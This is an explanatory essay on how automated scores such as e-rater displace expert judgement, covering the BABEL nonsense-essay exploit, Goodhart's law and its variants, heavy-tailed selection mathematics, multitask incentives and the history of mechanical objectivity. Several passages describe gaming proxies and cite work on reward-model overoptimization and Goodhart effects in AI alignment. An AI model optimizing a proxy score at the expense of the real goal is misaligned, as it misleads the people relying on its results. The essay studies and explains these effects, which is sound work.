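# How automated scores displace expert judgement, and why they seem objective

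## Scores, proxies and expert judgement

An automated score is a number that a computer assigns to a person, document or case by a fixed procedure. Lenders use such scores to decide who gets a loan, courts consult them on who might reoffend, and testing companies grade essays with them. In most of these settings a trained person used to decide alone, and often still decides in part. The score is sometimes better than that person's judgement, but sometimes people follow a poor score over expert judgement, partly because a number looks more objective than an opinion.

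Institutions use scores because they can rarely observe what they care about. A university, for example, wants to know whether an applicant can reason in writing, but it has only a page or two typed in half an hour. Automated essay scoring is a good first case because both the makers of the software and its critics have published tests of it.

### How a computer grades an essay

Ellis Batten Page developed the method in the 1960s. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes his distinction between a "trin", the intrinsic quality of real interest, and a "prox", a variable that one hopes will approximate it; Page coined both words. A computer in 1966 could not tell whether a student chose words aptly, but it could count the words in an essay that were not on a list of common ones, on the theory that students with good diction use rarer words. The usual terms today are *construct*,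 for the quality one wants to know about, and *proxy*, for something observable used in its place.

The best-documented system is e-rater, which belongs to Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for admission to graduate school. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the features it extracts. They include errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, the rarity and length of the words, sentence variety, organisation and development. Some of these are cruder than their names. According to Perelman, e-rater calculated organisation and development by counting the sections of an essay and their average length. A linear formula then combines the features:

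score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one feature and each w is its weight. The developers choose the weights that bring the result closest to the grades human readers gave many earlier essays. If students who used long words tended to get better grades, the weight for long words comes out positive, without anyone having to decide that long words deserve credit. The whole procedure is a *metric*, a fixed way of turning observations into a number, and the number it gives one essay is a *score*.

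Automated scoring works rather well on ordinary essays. In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared programs from nine vendors with human readers on eight sets of school essays, and concluded that the programs produced similar scores. On one set, scored from 2 to 12, the two human readers averaged 8.61 and 8.62 and the programs between 8.49 and 8.80. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that half of the sets tested whether students had understood a text, which is a different construct from writing. In those sets the study compared each human reader with the other, but compared the programs with the higher of the two human grades. A program can learn to round up toward that target, which gives it an advantage over a reader who does not know of it. The objection weakens the claim that the programs equalled human readers, but their scores were still quite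 similar.

### Nonsense essays and favoured styles

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates set out to show that an essay could do well on the proxies while having none of the quality they were meant to measure. Their program, the BABEL Generator, took one to three keywords and produced grammatical gibberish full of rare words. Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to a practice site where e-rater graded GRE answers from 1 to 6. Every essay got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6, including one with the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

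Cahill and Flor, who work at ETS, repeated the exercise with Chodorow on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 nonsense essays and report that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none as suspect. They attribute this to e-rater's linear formula. The nonsense essays had vocabulary values so extreme that they did not overlap at all with those of real essays that had earned similar scores, but the formula only adds up weighted values, without checking whether any student writes like that or whether the essay makes sense. The researchers then trained a detector, which separated nonsense from real essays perfectly on 41,260 test cases and flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 genuine exam answers.

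The nonsense essays prove that a high score did not require meaning, but it is less clear how many candidates have benefited from this in real exams. Both sides accept that candidates cannot run the generator in a test centre, and ETS normally sends an essay to further human readers when the human and automated scores are far apart. Perelman worries that candidates can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80 and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman replies that 5% is ten words in a 200-word essay.

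Differences between groups of real test takers are better evidence on that point. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers. They suspected that students were memorising long passages at coaching schools. A human reader may recognise that such a passage is irrelevant, but e-rater still gives full credit for its grammar and structure. African American candidates, by contrast, got lower scores from e-rater than from people. Perelman suggests that both gaps arose partly because the software reliably caught non-standard verb forms but missed more than half of the errors with articles.

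Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for the cause of the score differences in how human readers and e-rater grade. The human readers seemed to follow conditional rules, such as capping the grade for one serious fault regardless of other strengths. E-rater adds up weighted features, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. The differences did not harm candidates' results at the time because the GRE used e-rater only to check the human grade. By 2020, Perelman notes, ETS was averaging the human and e-rater scores when they closely agreed and calling in a second reader when they did not. The GRE still combines human review with e-rater, according to College Ave's *How is the GRE Scored?* (2026).

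Much of this describes older software. Newer scorers are often language models, neural networks that learn directly from the text of graded essays and need no hand-picked list of features. Their proxies are harder to inspect, but the target is still agreement with human grades. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained a model that agreed strongly with human grades, and at ETS Badola et al. (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Supgroup Representation in AI-Generated Texts*, still judge such a model by its agreement with people.

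General-purpose chatbots can also grade without any such training, but their results are less predictable. The Hechinger Report describes a 2024 experiment in which two ETS researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 13,121 school essays and the guide the human graders had used. The model's average score was 2.8 out of 6, against the humans' 3.7. It scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the humans did, and Asian Americans 1.1 points lower. The researchers could not explain the larger gap. It may have arisen because the model gave only three 6s, where humans gave 732, which would lower the scores of the strongest group of writers most. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a few graded samples might have changed its behaviour. Still, e-rater had favoured a group similar to the one GPT-4o marked down most, so a bias found in one automated scorer cannot be assumed to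 hold for another.

### What the score is supposed to show

*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it about the construct, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the score. An e-rater score may be decent evidence that a student can write fluent, correct English quickly, but poor evidence that the student can build an argument. The researcher Paul Deane has defended reading the score as a measure of fluency, arguing that fluency frees a writer's attention for harder things. Perelman replies that the supporting studies mostly tested young children on very short pieces, before keyboards and spellcheckers changed how people write.

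*Expert judgement* is an assessment by a trained person who weighs the evidence without a fixed formula. As ETS (2013) explains, human readers connect an essay with what they already know and can recognise irony, style and relevance. But readers in large testing programmes also work from a scoring guide and give each essay a number. Their grades are a proxy for the quality of the writing, and a program that reproduces those grades perfectly will also reproduce the readers' mistakes.

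### Three forms of displacement

*Displacement* is the replacement of expert judgement by a score. It can happen in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

An institution that forbids experts to depart from a score, or leaves them out altogether, has adopted a *mechanical rule*, a step-by-step procedure that gives the same answer whoever applies it. Aull cites WritePlacer, a writing test scored only by an automated tool. Texas relies only partly on such a rule for its state school tests. A program scores every written answer first, and the Texas Education Agency sends at least 25% of answers to people as well. School districts can also ask for a rescore, which can lead to an *override*, a human decision that replaces the result a score produced. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the tests Dallas sent back received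 higher scores. Districts have good reason to pick the tests they expect to gain from, so that figure is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

Experts can also keep the authority to decide but defer to the score. Teachers in the Hechinger reporter's webinars said they already grade with chatbots. A teacher who sees a score of 3 before reading an essay may well give it a 3, even though no rule requires it. The GRE procedure guards against this by having a person grade the essay before e-rater does.

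Displacement can also happen when people aim at the score itself, because the essays change before the expert sees them, even though no one overrules the expert. Perelman plausibly predicts that machine grading will push teachers into drilling word lists and padded prose. Human graders attract the same behaviour. Readers at Brooklyn College found a batch of papers that strung together "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern, but a formula might have given credit for it. Raising a score without improving the construct is *gaming*. Some aiming at the score is harmless, since a student who learns to spell for the sake of the grade can still spell afterwards.

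Giving experts the right to override a score means they no longer have to follow it, but it doesn't make them less likely to defer to it. Neither that right nor a warning to the experts stops students from writing to suit the scoring formula.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) argues that most current AI is also built to optimize a score. Training a neural network means adjusting it until some number, usually a measure of error, is as small as possible. That number is only a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, so Thomas and Uminsky expect the problem to grow as machines get better at hitting targets. In one of their examples, which involves no gaming, a model meant to predict strokes from medical records picked out colonoscopies and benign breast lumps as warning signs.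 The records showed who had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned who uses health care.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap in AI research. Automatic scores for systems that explain their answers correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations.

The argument is convincing about the gap between measure and goal, but less convincing as a criticism of every trained system. An essay scorer is trained to match human graders, and a closer match is a real but limited improvement. Much of the damage comes later, when writers learn what earns points. Thomas and Uminsky do not want to abolish metrics. They recommend using several at once, alongside qualitative accounts, and involving the people the metrics will affect.

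### Why institutions want scores

Cost is the most obvious reason automated scores replace expert judgement. When Texas redesigned its tests, the number of written answers rose six- to sevenfold. The state had hired about 6,000 temporary graders in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 a year later, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Officials estimated that using only human graders would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Speed matters too. The case for machines is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because the cheap alternative to a computer-graded essay is often a multiple-choice question, which may be a worse proxy for writing than anything e-rater measures.

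Scores also offer consistency, since a fixed formula gives the same essay the same grade every time, while two readers may disagree and one reader may tire. They offer protection against favouritism too, because a formula has no personal ties to students and an official who follows it cannot easily be accused of favouring anyone. That protection is one source of what historians call mechanical objectivity, the ideal of following rules that leave no room for personal discretion. Mechanical objectivity does not always persuade people. The education researcher David DeMatthews told The Austin Chronicle that the Texas dispute is "fundamentally about public trust".

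Scores also deserve to be taken seriously because, in many fields, simple formulas predict outcomes better than experts do. Whether displacing expert judgement does harm therefore depends on questions that evidence from essay grading alone cannot answer. Is the score or the expert closer to the truth, and about which construct? If a program agrees with human graders, how well do the graders agree with each other? Do people adjust their judgement toward a wrong score as readily as toward a right one? How do professionals use the power to override a score, and what happens to the people they assess when that power is gone? When money or a career depends on a score and the score rises, does the quality it is meant to measure rise too?

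## How a proxy comes apart from what it measures

Most writers credit the British economist Charles Goodhart with the idea that a measure fails once people act on it. His claim was narrower than the law named after him, and it differs from two later claims that people often confuse with it.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many set targets for the quantity of money. There are several measures of money, depending on which bank deposits one includes, and each country tended to pick the one whose past relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

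At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be his own, he describes this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Later evidence gave the remark some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites Andersen's 1985 comparison of developed economies, which found that in each country the targeted measure of money had a different relationship with the economy from the untargeted ones.

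In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples shows both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. The clearance rate became less accurate, and the courts began to reward people for admitting to more crimes.

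The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it shows about any particular student.

Evidence for one of these claims is not always evidence for the others. Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without any dishonesty if people move their money. Campbell predicted harm to the thing being measured, and thought it would grow as the number was used more. Strathern's claim is only that the number will become less informative. If most students earned upper seconds because they had worked harder, the degree class would be less informative about each of them, but their education would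 have improved. She also worded her claim as all-or-nothing, and the mathematics below suggests that this is too strong as a general rule.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a *Goodhart effect* as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four ways this can happen.

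Regressional effects occur because every proxy contains some error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks cases where the error was favourable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional as players than they are in height.

In an extremal effect, selecting for high scores picks cases outside the range in which the proxy worked. An instrument that measures ordinary winds well may read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits, and so understate the damage to expect. Perelman's nonsense essays, with their extreme vocabulary values, are a similar case. The change can be sudden, so a proxy can pass every test on ordinary cases and still fail on the unusual ones that score highest. This makes extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

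Causal effects arise when someone changes a proxy without changing whatever made it a useful measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. Picking the longer of two honestly written answers may still tend to select the better one, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information.

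The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect the money, and India ended up with more cobras than before. Gaming an exam is also adversarial, and a person who games a score may use any of the other three mechanisms to do it.

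The distinctions are useful mainly because the remedies differ. An institution can correct for ordinary error by discounting high scores, and it can send cases outside the familiar range to a person. For causal effects, it needs to check whether raising the proxy also raises what the proxy is meant to measure. None of these remedies works reliably against an adversary, who can study them and adapt.

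*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the original law was not about regressional effects. The second objection seems right as history, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their categories do not match the original discussions. Still, regressional effects may explain part of what Goodhart saw. A central bank that picks the relationship with the best record has probably picked one that was partly lucky, so it should expect the relationship to weaken even if nobody reacts to the target. This effect would not explain why a chosen measure ended up worse than the ones the bank had rejected.

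### The arithmetic of selection

Regressional effects are the easiest to calculate. Suppose that

score = quality + error

Quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The error is also normal with an average of 0, and it is independent of quality. Its standard deviation, or typical size, is σ, so its variance is σ². The score is unbiased, meaning that repeated scores of the same essay would average out to its true quality.

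What quality should one expect from an essay with a score of 4? Eric Neyman works through the same problem in *How much do you believe your results?*, with medical trials in place of essays. For normal distributions, expected quality is a constant k times the score. One can find k by writing the average of quality × score in two ways:

average of quality × score = average of quality² + average of quality × error = 1 + 0 = 1

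average of quality × score = k × average of score² = k × (1 + σ²)

Therefore k = 1 / (1 + σ²). If the error has the same variance as quality, k is one half, and a score of 4 implies an expected quality of 2. The essay is probably good, but error probably also raised its score by the same amount. If the error's standard deviation is 2, its variance is 4 and k falls to one fifth, so the same score implies an expected quality of 0.8.

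| Standard deviation of the error | Correlation of score and quality | Expected quality at a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

This discount is easy to miss because the score is unbiased. If an examiner sent every essay with a score of 4 to be scored again, and the fresh errors varied as much as quality does, the new scores would average 2.

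However, as long as the error is normally distributed and equally large for everyone, a higher score always implies a higher expected quality. An institution that wants the best candidate should therefore still take the one with the highest score, but expect that candidate to be less good than the score suggests.

That changes if some scores are noisier than others and nobody knows which. Neyman supposes that the error has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half. A very high score almost certainly came from a noisy trial, so it should be discounted much more than a fairly high score, which could easily have come from a precise one. Expected quality is about 0.64 at a score of 2.5 but only about 0.53 at a score of 4, although it later rises again. When Neyman instead lets the noise vary continuously, with no upper limit, expected quality peaks at 0.57, at a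 score of about 2.8, and stays below that at every higher score.

### Why the highest scores can be nearly uninformative

The result depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution has a light tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that among values at least four standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. Very large errors are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from good quality combined with fairly good luck.

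The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values are far more common than in a light-tailed one. If the error in a score is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score is most likely due to an enormous error, and the score is almost no evidence of quality.

The difference can be large. In a crude example, a program scores 999 of every 1,000 essays perfectly and adds 10 points to the other one, chosen at random. Only about three essays in ten million deserve a score above 5, but about one in a thousand gets one by mistake. Almost all the essays scoring above 5 are therefore mis-scored, and their average quality is ordinary. Yet across all the essays, score and quality have a correlation of 0.95. If the errors were normally distributed and the correlation were the same, an essay scoring 5 would have an expected quality of about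 4.5.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version, assuming that quality and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the expected quality of cases scoring above a cut-off returns to the population average as the cut-off rises, so selecting the very highest scores works no better than selecting at random. If the tail of the error is lighter than an exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows indefinitely as the cut-off rises.

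Moderate selection can still help when the error has a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give an example in which the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the cut-off increases, expected quality first rises and then falls back toward the average.

Score and quality can become negatively correlated among the top cases. Suppose that an essay's score is its quality plus an error, and that the cut-off is 10. A worthless essay, with a quality of 0, needs an error of at least 10 to pass. Under one power law, errors of at least 10 average 15, so the worthless essays that pass have an average score of 15. A perfect essay, with a quality of 1, needs an error of only 9. Errors of at least 9 average 13.5, so the perfect essays that pass have an average score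 of 14.5. Far fewer than half of all essays pass, and among those that do, worthless essays score slightly higher on average than perfect ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give rough limits on how selective it is safe to be. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.99 and the error follows a power law of this kind, selecting fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive. If the error is normal and the correlation is the same, the limit by their formula is about one case in 50 billion. These are approximations for particular distributions, and no institution should use them as admissions policy. But they show that a high correlation does not by itself make strict selection safe.

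### Benign, weak and strong cases

In most real settings the error probably depends on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent and defines four outcomes for the cases above a cut-off as it rises toward its maximum.

| Outcome | What happens to expected quality | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It rises to its maximum, and the score still helps to rank the top cases | Quality is heavy-tailed; the error is light-tailed and independent |
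| Benign | It rises to its maximum, but the correlation between score and quality among the top cases falls to zero | Quality and error are both normal, and quality varies more than the error |
| Weak | It stays below its maximum | Quality is light-tailed; the error is heavy-tailed and independent |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Quality is light-tailed; the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is lowest |

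If quality and error are independent and both heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

The benign case covers the selection arithmetic above, but it also allows quality and error to be related. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them, which is positive when better work also tends to get more favourable errors. For a high cut-off m, expected quality is then approximately

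m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half the cut-off, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi require a to be larger than b. This rules out an error that falls by more than one point for each point that quality rises, which would give the worst work the highest scores. The requirement is stricter than necessary when the error is independent, because expected quality then rises with the cut-off however large b is.

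Their strong case rests on a construction in which quality cannot fall below zero and the error tends to be large when quality is close to zero. Raising the cut-off therefore selects worse and worse cases. In one version, doubling the cut-off divides expected quality by four. The decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail, whereas for independent errors a heavier tail makes things worse. The construction proves that a score can lead to the worst outcomes, but not that any particular score does. An essay scorer would come close to it if its errors raised the scores of the emptiest essays the most.

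El-Mhamdi had used some of these names differently a year earlier, which can cause confusion. In the 2024 paper, an effect is weak if the correlation among the top cases is close to zero and strong if it is negative. Expected quality can still be decent when the correlation is negative, so a "strong" effect in the earlier sense may be much less harmful than one in the later sense.

### Paying for one task among several

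A score can also do harm even when it is accurate. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The teacher may spend the time on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

In the model, the worker divides effort between the tasks, and the employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus that depends on the measured results. Those results depend partly on luck, and the worker dislikes risk, so a noisier measure justifies a smaller bonus. If an hour on the measured task makes an hour on the unmeasured one more burdensome, a bonus for the first also discourages work on the second.

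In a simplified example that leaves out luck, a writing teacher spends five hours a week on grammar, which a test measures accurately, and five on argument, which no test measures. The teaching's value to the school is the hours on grammar multiplied by the hours on argument, so it starts at 25. The school then introduces a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of grammar results.

Let x be the change in grammar hours and y the change in argument hours. The burden of these changes on the teacher is ½x² + ½y² + kxy, where k runs from 0, if the tasks do not compete, to 1, if an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on the other. The teacher adjusts the week until the added burden of another hour of either kind equals its reward, so x + ky = 2 and y + kx = 0. If k is 1, no division of the week satisfies both equations, and the teacher spends no hours on argument.

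| Situation | Hours on grammar | Hours on argument | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Bonus, tasks do not compete (k = 0) | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| Bonus, tasks compete partly (k = 0.5) | 7.7 | 3.7 | 28 |
| Bonus, tasks compete fully (k = 1) | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Grammar results show real improvement in every row with a bonus, and they improve most where the school loses everything it values. The school could not detect this loss from the test alone, because the test measures grammar correctly and nobody has cheated. Campbell reported a similar problem in Soviet industry, where factories judged by the weight of their output made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, and factories judged by the number of items made their smallest.

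Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better with a fixed salary, even if it can measure one task very well. This assumes the worker will make some effort without a bonus, as the teacher does here. The employer could also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, but this works only if the tasks can be separated. Something would probably be lost if one teacher handled an essay's grammar and another handled its argument.

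The middle rows support a less pessimistic reading. When the tasks compete only partly, the same bonus that ruins the teaching under full competition improves it. The school is slightly better off even after allowing for the teacher's extra effort.

### What the theory cannot settle

These models show what can happen under stated conditions, but they cannot show how large the effects are in any real school, court or hospital. That depends on the size and tail of the error, how the error varies with quality, how selective the institution is, and how strongly people respond to rewards. The institution usually does not know these things, and it cannot observe the error without observing quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi make the same point and call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are.

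A proxy that correlated well with its target in past data can still select a poor option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommended content to a user, and they tried 100,000 settings of it. Their test underestimated how far the user's tastes would shift toward what the algorithm had already shown. Across the settings, test results had a correlation of 0.8 with true performance. But the setting with the best test result had a true performance of 986, while the best available setting reached 56,539. The researchers say that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about practice.

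There is some direct evidence on tails, though not from schools or courts. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot answers and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors were light-tailed too.

The assumption that quality and error are independent is harder to defend. A review posted beneath *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that a proxy typically fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar circumstances, and that this is nothing like random noise. The post itself accepts that the two will be related in real life. It adds that the relationship could help as well as hurt, because some excellent work, such as a formal mathematical proof, is unusually easy to check.

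An institution can find its own errors by reassessing a sample of cases, including many with high scores, using an independent method. In essay grading and many other fields, the obvious method is to ask experts, who also make errors. If their errors are similar to the score's, such as giving too much credit for long words, the experts and the score will agree on cases where both are wrong.

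## Why numbers seem objective

When an expert and a score disagree, people tend to call the score the objective one. They may mean that it matches the facts, that anyone who applied the procedure would get the same result, or that nobody's interests or sympathies influenced it.

A fixed metric guarantees only consistency, and e-rater scored Perelman's nonsense essays as consistently as real ones. A metric may also help prevent favouritism, but it can still favour a group without anyone intending it, as e-rater apparently did with candidates who had memorised long passages. A score can also be consistent and impartial but wrong, like the reading from a bathroom scale that adds three kilos to everyone's weight.

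People often assume that numbers are true. Theodore Porter, a historian of science, warns in *Our touching faith in numbers* that data can mislead because they seem basic and unfiltered. Counts of Covid-19 deaths looked like plain facts, even though the rules for registering a death differed from place to place. Some deaths were recorded late because of weekends, and the cause could remain unknown if the patient never reached a hospital.

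### From corrected drawings to photographs

*Objectivity* (2007), by Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, traces how scientists came to value keeping their own judgement out of their work. It follows this change through scientific atlases, the illustrated books from which botanists, anatomists and others learned what to look for. An eighteenth-century atlas-maker would typically draw an ideal or characteristic specimen. If the plant on the desk had a torn leaf, the artist drew a whole one, because the picture was supposed to show the species. In the nineteenth century, many scientists came to see such corrections as a temptation to resist. They preferred photographs and fixed procedures, which kept their own expectations out of the images. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity.

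One of their examples is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who for years drew the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical. When he managed to photograph splashes in the 1890s, they were irregular, and he realised he had been discarding his irregular drawings as accidents.

Photography corrected a bias in Worthington's case, but a photograph of a torn leaf accurately shows one plant and may be a poor guide to the species. In the twentieth century some atlas-makers returned to what Daston and Galison call trained judgement. Frederic and Erna Gibbs, in an atlas of brain-wave recordings, advised readers not to sacrifice accuracy to objectivity, which implies that the two can conflict.

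### Actuaries, engineers and accountants

Worthington imposed this discipline on himself, whereas Porter studied professions on which outsiders tried to impose it. In *Trust in Numbers* (first edition 1995), Porter (2020) argues that professions adopt strict quantification when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own discretion. He rejects the usual explanation for the spread of numbers in public life, which is that other fields wanted to imitate the success of physics.

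British actuaries were strong enough as a profession to defend their use of judgement. A life insurer collects premiums for years before it pays most claims, so it can look healthy long after it has promised more than it can afford. After several scandals, a parliamentary committee asked actuaries in 1853 how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. *The Report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, published in the actuaries' journal a year later, discussed the outcome.

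Experienced actuaries from reputable companies replied that no fixed procedure would do. In Porter's account, quoted on the blog Surfing Complexity, they said that soundness depended on judgement and discretion, and that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". A decade earlier, the actuary Charles Ansell had told another committee that the job of government actuary might go to some gifted mathematician fresh from university, "without any experience whatever". Jerome Ravetz recounts in *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, that the profession also argued that too much openness would alarm the public unnecessarily. It proposed informal, private understandings instead, and largely got its way.

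The actuaries objected to a number that anyone could compute and that would bind them. They can hardly have objected to numbers in general, since calculation was their trade. They also had an obvious interest in avoiding inspection, so their testimony is weak evidence that rules would have failed. McFall, in *A 'good, average man'*, gives their view some independent support by arguing that calculation played a necessary but limited role in making markets for life insurance. But McFall also finds that early insurers were slow to change their practices as statistical knowledge grew, which counts against their judgement.

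French state engineers kept their discretion too. The founding of the École Polytechnique in 1794 first gave them a collective identity, according to *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*. They helped decide which public works the state should build and developed ways to calculate what those works were worth. In an 1844 paper, one of these engineers, Jules Dupuit, reasoned that the toll people pay to cross a bridge understates its value to them. If someone would have paid ten francs and the toll is three, the bridge gives that person seven francs' worth of benefit beyond the toll. Vatin notes that this theory contributed to debates about what to charge for public services and whether railways were worth building.

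The French engineers therefore had something close to cost-benefit analysis some ninety years before American law required it. But no rule obliged them to follow the result, and they successfully resisted pressure to turn their judgement into rules others could apply. According to Hagendijk's review of the book, Porter's explanation is that they were a professional elite and firmly part of a centralised state.

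The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and waterways, lost its discretion. Early in the twentieth century its figures were usually accepted on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and rarely examined the figures closely. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study every major US river basin. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could go ahead. Porter describes the act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits" (quoted in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning*, 2004).

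The law changed little at first. But spending on water projects rose enormously, which attracted stronger opponents. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) describes how they used the new standard to challenge the Corps. Electricity companies did not want competition from public dams. They said the Corps had exaggerated the benefits of its power by ignoring how consumption varied over the day. Railway companies, which did not want competition from canals, questioned its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. The opponents won few of these battles, but they forced the Corps to explain its methods in public, and it could no longer simply appeal to its own judgement.

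The Corps's worst fight was with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance between irrigation benefits and flood-control benefits, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. To prevent another such dispute, officials worked out uniform methods under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget, and the agencies increasingly hired academic economists to apply them.

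Engineers at the same agency who followed its method exactly would have got the same result. But the two agencies' results could not both be true, and each agency's method suited its own mission. A uniform method removes the contradiction, which is an improvement, but its errors then affect every agency that uses it.

American accountants lost a similar contest. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued that accountancy was an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement than on standardised figures. As late as 1941 the accountant Walter Wilcox warned that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". But regulators feared that without common standards investors would lose confidence in accounts, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating the rules.

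Porter sees the same pattern in research. Standard statistical tests caught on early in drug testing, educational psychology and parapsychology, where outsiders had particular reasons to doubt the researchers or wanted to control the results. High-energy physicists, by contrast, depend heavily on knowing whose work to trust.

### Audits and common scales

People who distrust a profession often cannot check its work directly, so they check its records. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that auditing had spread from company accounts to public services such as hospitals and universities, and that auditors often examined an organisation's systems for monitoring itself more than they examined its work. *The Measure Is the Arena* (Voinea, 2026) summarises Power's view of audit as a ritual of assurance that reshapes the institutions it claims to inspect. A school may respond to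 audits by writing targets and documenting its procedures, and still teach badly. But good records make some failures, such as missing money, much harder to hide.

To compare unlike things, someone has to put them on one scale. In a 1998 paper, Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called this commensuration, the translation of differences in quality into differences in quantity. A dam may protect a town, water farms and flood a valley. Once analysts express all three effects in dollars, they can add and subtract them. This makes a hard decision manageable, but whoever sets the scale also decides which differences to ignore.

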